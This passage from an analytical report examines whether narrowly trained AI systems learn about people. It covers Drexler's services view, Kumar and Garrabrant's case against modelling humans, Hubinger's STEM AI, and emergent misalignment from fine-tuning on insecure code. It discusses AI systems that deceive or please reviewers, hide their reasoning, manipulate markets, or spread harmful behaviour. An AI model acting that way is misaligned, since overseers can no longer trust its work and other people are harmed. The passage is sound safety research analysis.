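Deep Blue also tests only part of Hofstadter's assumption. Its strength came mainly from fast search and chess knowledge that its engineers built in, so it can't show what a network would pick up while learning the game. Karvonen's chess network is a better test. It learned to represent the board and the players' skill, which is more than Deep Blue's critics might have expected from a narrow program, but nothing in its training data could have taught it about poetry.

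### Services with broad knowledge

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. He argued that it need not be a single agent with its own goals. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could become general even if the individual services did not.

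Drexler assumed that a system's behaviour could stay narrow even if its knowledge was broad. His main example is machine translation. A perfect translator would need to know about sport, chemistry, history and what motivates people, since all of these come up in texts, but it would still only translate text.

Translation is a narrow objective, but unlike in return prediction, nearly every part of a sentence's meaning affects the output. The return forecaster in the four-headlines example could treat the dismissed fraud case and the hospital contract as the same event, but a translator has to distinguish them because the two headlines have different translations.

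The translation systems of the time had already learned some of this. Drexler describes a Google network that translated between 12 pairs of languages with 278 million weights, no more than Google had used for a single pair. It came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages lay close together, and far from those of sentences with other meanings. Drexler takes this to mean that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent of any one language. So a narrow objective can produce a good deal of language understanding when the data are broad and the output depends on what the text means.

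Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would be more complex to build than a set of services.

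Drexler thought his broader account still fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs by fine-tuning and prompting. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. The fine-tuned forecasters described earlier were made this way. So his forecast was better about how people would use AI than about where its abilities would come from. He was still cautious about use, warning that language models can imitate many kinds of people and could readily try to act like the worst kinds of agent.

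The forecast also depends on the task. Drexler considered broad knowledge harmless in itself for jobs such as driving a car or planning a city's transport, but he warned of enormous risks if an autonomous corporation used similar knowledge to pursue profit without constraint. A system that only forecasts returns fits his idea of a bounded service, but a trading system that is allowed to do anything to increase its profit does not, even if both start from the same language model.

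### The case for not modelling people

Drexler thought models of what people approve of could help keep AI safe. Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw a danger in such models. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they proposed more work on safe AI systems that don't model human preferences, thought or behaviour.

Their first reason is that people checking a system's work may miss its flaws. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people review the design before building it. If the system has learned what reviewers like, they may approve a bad design because the system has made it look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student studying past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

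A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 30 percent of a system's designs are good and that all of these pass review. If the system knows nothing about reviewers, perhaps 10 percent of its bad designs also pass. The chance that a design which passed is good is then

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 81 percent

If the system has learned to please reviewers and 80 percent of its bad designs pass, the chance that an approved design is good falls to 35 percent. Learning about people might also help the system design better networks. But even if 60 percent of its designs were good, that chance would be only 65 percent, so the review would be a weaker safeguard even though the system was better at its job.

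The second reason is that developers' mistakes could do more harm. If a bug reversed the objective of a system built to satisfy human preferences, the system would pursue what people want least. The same bug in a system built to solve puzzles would be much less dangerous. A good psychological model would also make it easier for a faulty system to manipulate people or hide what it was doing. More speculatively, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a detailed model of a person might be capable of suffering, and that a system that models people might be slightly more likely to develop unintended goal-seeking parts, because people pursue goals.

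The proposal assumes that a system will not learn to model people if its data contain little about them. It suggests, for example, that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. The game experiments support this, since a network trained on random games had no player's skill to learn.

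Market data don't meet this condition, even without any text. Acero's network learned the mix of traders from anonymous orders. A trading system with a similar model of real traders could learn to buy a little, prompting others to buy more, and then sell to them at a higher price. This would be a form of manipulation, even though the system would have no model of the other traders' beliefs. So lacking a theory of mind is not enough to make a market system safe in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

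### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a more specific version of the idea, called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The system would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would inspect its internal activity for signs of reasoning about other subjects. Without complex models of human behaviour, it should be much less able to trick people.

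Hubinger didn't think this alone would make the system safe. He expected the most capable STEM AIs to tend to develop goals that conflict with people's, so preventing this would still require other methods. A system limited to technical problems could also build another system without that limit. If the approach worked, though, the benefits could be very large, and he mentioned protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major diseases.

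The proposal requires training from random weights on narrow data. Fine-tuning a language model on physics problems would not produce STEM AI in Hubinger's sense, because the model would already have learned about people in pretraining. Michaud and colleagues noted that today's best mathematics models are broad, which suggests that developers have mostly started from pretrained language models instead.

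### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that such systems would be less useful, because a system needs information about what people want in order to do it. Each yes-or-no fact about people's wishes can halve the number of acceptable plans. If twenty such facts would pick out the best transit network from about a million candidates, a system that lacked five of them would be left with 32 candidates and no way to choose among them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They say that people, or other systems that don't model humans, would first have to turn useful tasks into precise problems, and that it is hard to see how to do this in complex domains.

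The objection is much weaker for problems that people can already state precisely. AlphaFold needed no information about human wishes to predict the shape of a protein, and a system doesn't need it to find a proof that a computer can check. But these successes don't show that a system could learn to reason well across all of science without text. Critics doubt this, because people's explanations contain methods of reasoning that a network would otherwise have to discover for itself, perhaps with an enormous amount of computation. Supporters reply that developers could build in what is known about good reasoning without training the system to imitate people.

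The loss of oversight is a separate problem. In many safety methods, people judge how a system reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right. Those judgements contain information about the people who make them, so a system trained on them may learn to model its judges. Developers could avoid this by scoring only the results, but then they might reward bad reasoning that happened to give a good answer. Supporters hope that inspecting the system's internal activity would compensate. They think distinguishing reasoning about physics from reasoning about people will be easier than distinguishing honest reasoning about people from manipulation. But nobody can yet rely on such inspection, because probes can miss what a network represents, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did.

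STEM AI also couldn't help researchers make other systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. Hubinger considers this a serious disadvantage, because the technology a STEM AI produces might make advanced AI easier to build without making the next system any more likely to be safe. He suggests that it could focus on technologies that might help with safety, such as computer emulations of the human brain, but is unsure whether this would work.

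Technical data can also contain information about people. A textbook author chooses exercises with students' likely mistakes in mind, and a scientist writing a paper answers doubts that a reviewer might raise. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Next-token prediction would reward a model for learning from this information when it helped predict the text. Even if only 1 percent of 100 billion tokens of technical writing concerned people, that would be a billion tokens, or about 4 billion characters. Radford and colleagues' network learned to track reviewers' mood from about ten times as much text, but all of it was product reviews.

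Developers could reduce these traces by training on measurements, simulations and formal proofs instead of technical prose. Some traces would probably remain, but developers may not need to remove them all. A model that has learned a little about how textbook authors write is still far less able to manipulate someone than a model trained on novels, arguments and private conversations. Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether a system will model people, because they think it is important to do this either very well or not at all. The remaining traces make it hard to avoid modeling people entirely.

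No one has fully tested either proposal. The evidence from narrow networks mostly supports the assumption that systems trained on data with few traces of people learn little about them. It gives much less support to the hope that such systems could do most of what people want from advanced AI.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In his review, Drexler wrote that fine-tuning and similar methods help keep general models focused on their tasks, though imperfectly. This might suggest that a model fine-tuned on one kind of task will change how it does that task and otherwise stay much the same, but that forecast assumes that training transfers very little beyond the examples.

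In 2025, Betley and co-authors reported a clear exception, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models to write code that works but leaves an opening for attackers, such as a login page that passes whatever a visitor types directly to a database, so that an attacker can type commands. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll explains that this training can lead to problems with no direct connection to the original task, including extreme responses, malicious recommendations and deceptive behaviour.

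The training doesn't make every answer harmful. Haya Coll says the broad effects appear in some cases, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes them as uneven across test questions. So the finding disproves the assumption that narrow fine-tuning always has narrow effects, but it isn't enough to predict how a particular model will change.

The training objective helps to explain how this can happen. A model can lower its loss on insecure code by learning to write insecure code when someone asks for a program, or by becoming more willing to cause harm in general. If all the training examples are programs, the two changes can fit them equally well. As with the four headlines, the loss doesn't reward a distinction that is absent from the training data, in this case between programs and everything else.

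Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for the narrower change by varying the learning schedule, which controls how quickly training adjusts the weights. They wanted a model that fitted the narrow training data just as well but behaved better on other questions, and they found no strong examples. This suggests that training tends towards the broader change, though a different method might still produce the narrower one. Adding examples of good answers to unrelated questions would be more direct, because the loss would then penalise a general willingness to cause harm.

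They also examined how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. If h(x) is the activity on a prompt x before training and h′(x) is the activity afterwards, the change is

Δ(x) = h′(x) − h(x)

Δ(x) on the training prompts had moderate to high similarity to Δ(x) on the unrelated test questions. If training affected only programming, Δ(x) should be small on the unrelated questions, or at least different in kind. The result fits the idea that fine-tuning causes one general shift, which affects unrelated questions too. Similarity alone doesn't prove that the shift causes the harmful answers, which would take a causal test like those described earlier.

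The model's state before fine-tuning matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity on particular questions before the narrow training to partly predict how well or badly it would behave on those questions afterward. This worked with both the pretrained model and the version already trained to follow instructions. The narrow training therefore seems to act on existing tendencies, which would help explain why its effects are uneven.

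A popular explanation is that the model has learned from text to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A person who secretly leaves security holes in other people's programs might also lie or give dangerous advice. Training a model to write such code could make it more likely to write like such a person, whatever the subject. This explanation fits the similar changes in activity, but so does a general increase in harmful answers that involves no character.

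On any of these accounts, emergent misalignment is a spread of behaviour, not a new ability. The model could already write deceptive text and recognise a malicious recommendation. Training on insecure programs made it more likely to produce such output. A network trained from scratch only on insecure programs could not give malicious medical advice, because it would never have learned enough language. The finding is therefore no evidence that narrow training can produce general language or social understanding.

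Fine-tuning a language model to predict market returns gives it no examples of honest or dishonest conduct, so there is no particular reason to expect it to become deceptive. Rewarding it for profit in a market where misleading other traders is profitable would be more worrying, because the reward could favour deception and the habit might spread beyond trading. Less harmful habits can also spread, as they did when OpenForecaster8B's calibration improved on science questions and the office-trained model tested more of its software.

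### What to expect from each market predictor

The table combines these results with the earlier evidence on prices, news and language models. "Strong" means the expectation follows from what a system can read or output, or several kinds of experiment support it. "Moderate" means the experiments are indirect or have important gaps, and "weak" means the expectation rests mainly on reasoning.

| Predictor | Ability or effect | What to expect | Evidence |
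|---|---|---|---|
| Price-only | Word meaning | none | strong: its data contain no words |
| Price-only | Population model | a useful model of how groups of traders behave | strong in simulated markets, moderate in real ones |
| Price-only | Theory of mind | little or none | moderate: the objective gives little reason to learn it, but standard tests can't be applied |
| Price-only | Spread of behaviour | possible in other markets, impossible in conversation | strong for conversation, weak for other markets |
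| News-and-returns | Word meaning | the tone of common financial words and a few phrases, with little grammar | moderate: word lists learned from returns, and estimates of how little returns can teach |
| News-and-returns | Population model | how investors usually react to common kinds of news | moderate: such systems predict returns, but the evidence for what they represent is indirect |
| News-and-returns | Theory of mind | little or none | weak: mainly an argument from how little returns can teach |
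| News-and-returns | Spread of behaviour | mistakes on unfamiliar text, but no change in conversation | strong for conversation, since it outputs only a forecast |
| Language-model-based | Word meaning | extensive, nearly all from pretraining | strong |
| Language-model-based | Population model | broad knowledge from pretraining, which training on outcomes or choices can improve | moderate: the best evidence comes from psychology experiments |
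| Language-model-based | Theory of mind | useful but unreliable, and mostly from pretraining | moderate for pretraining, weak for any effect of market training |
| Language-model-based | Spread of behaviour | possible, whether helpful or harmful | strong for some kinds of fine-tuning, weak for training on returns |
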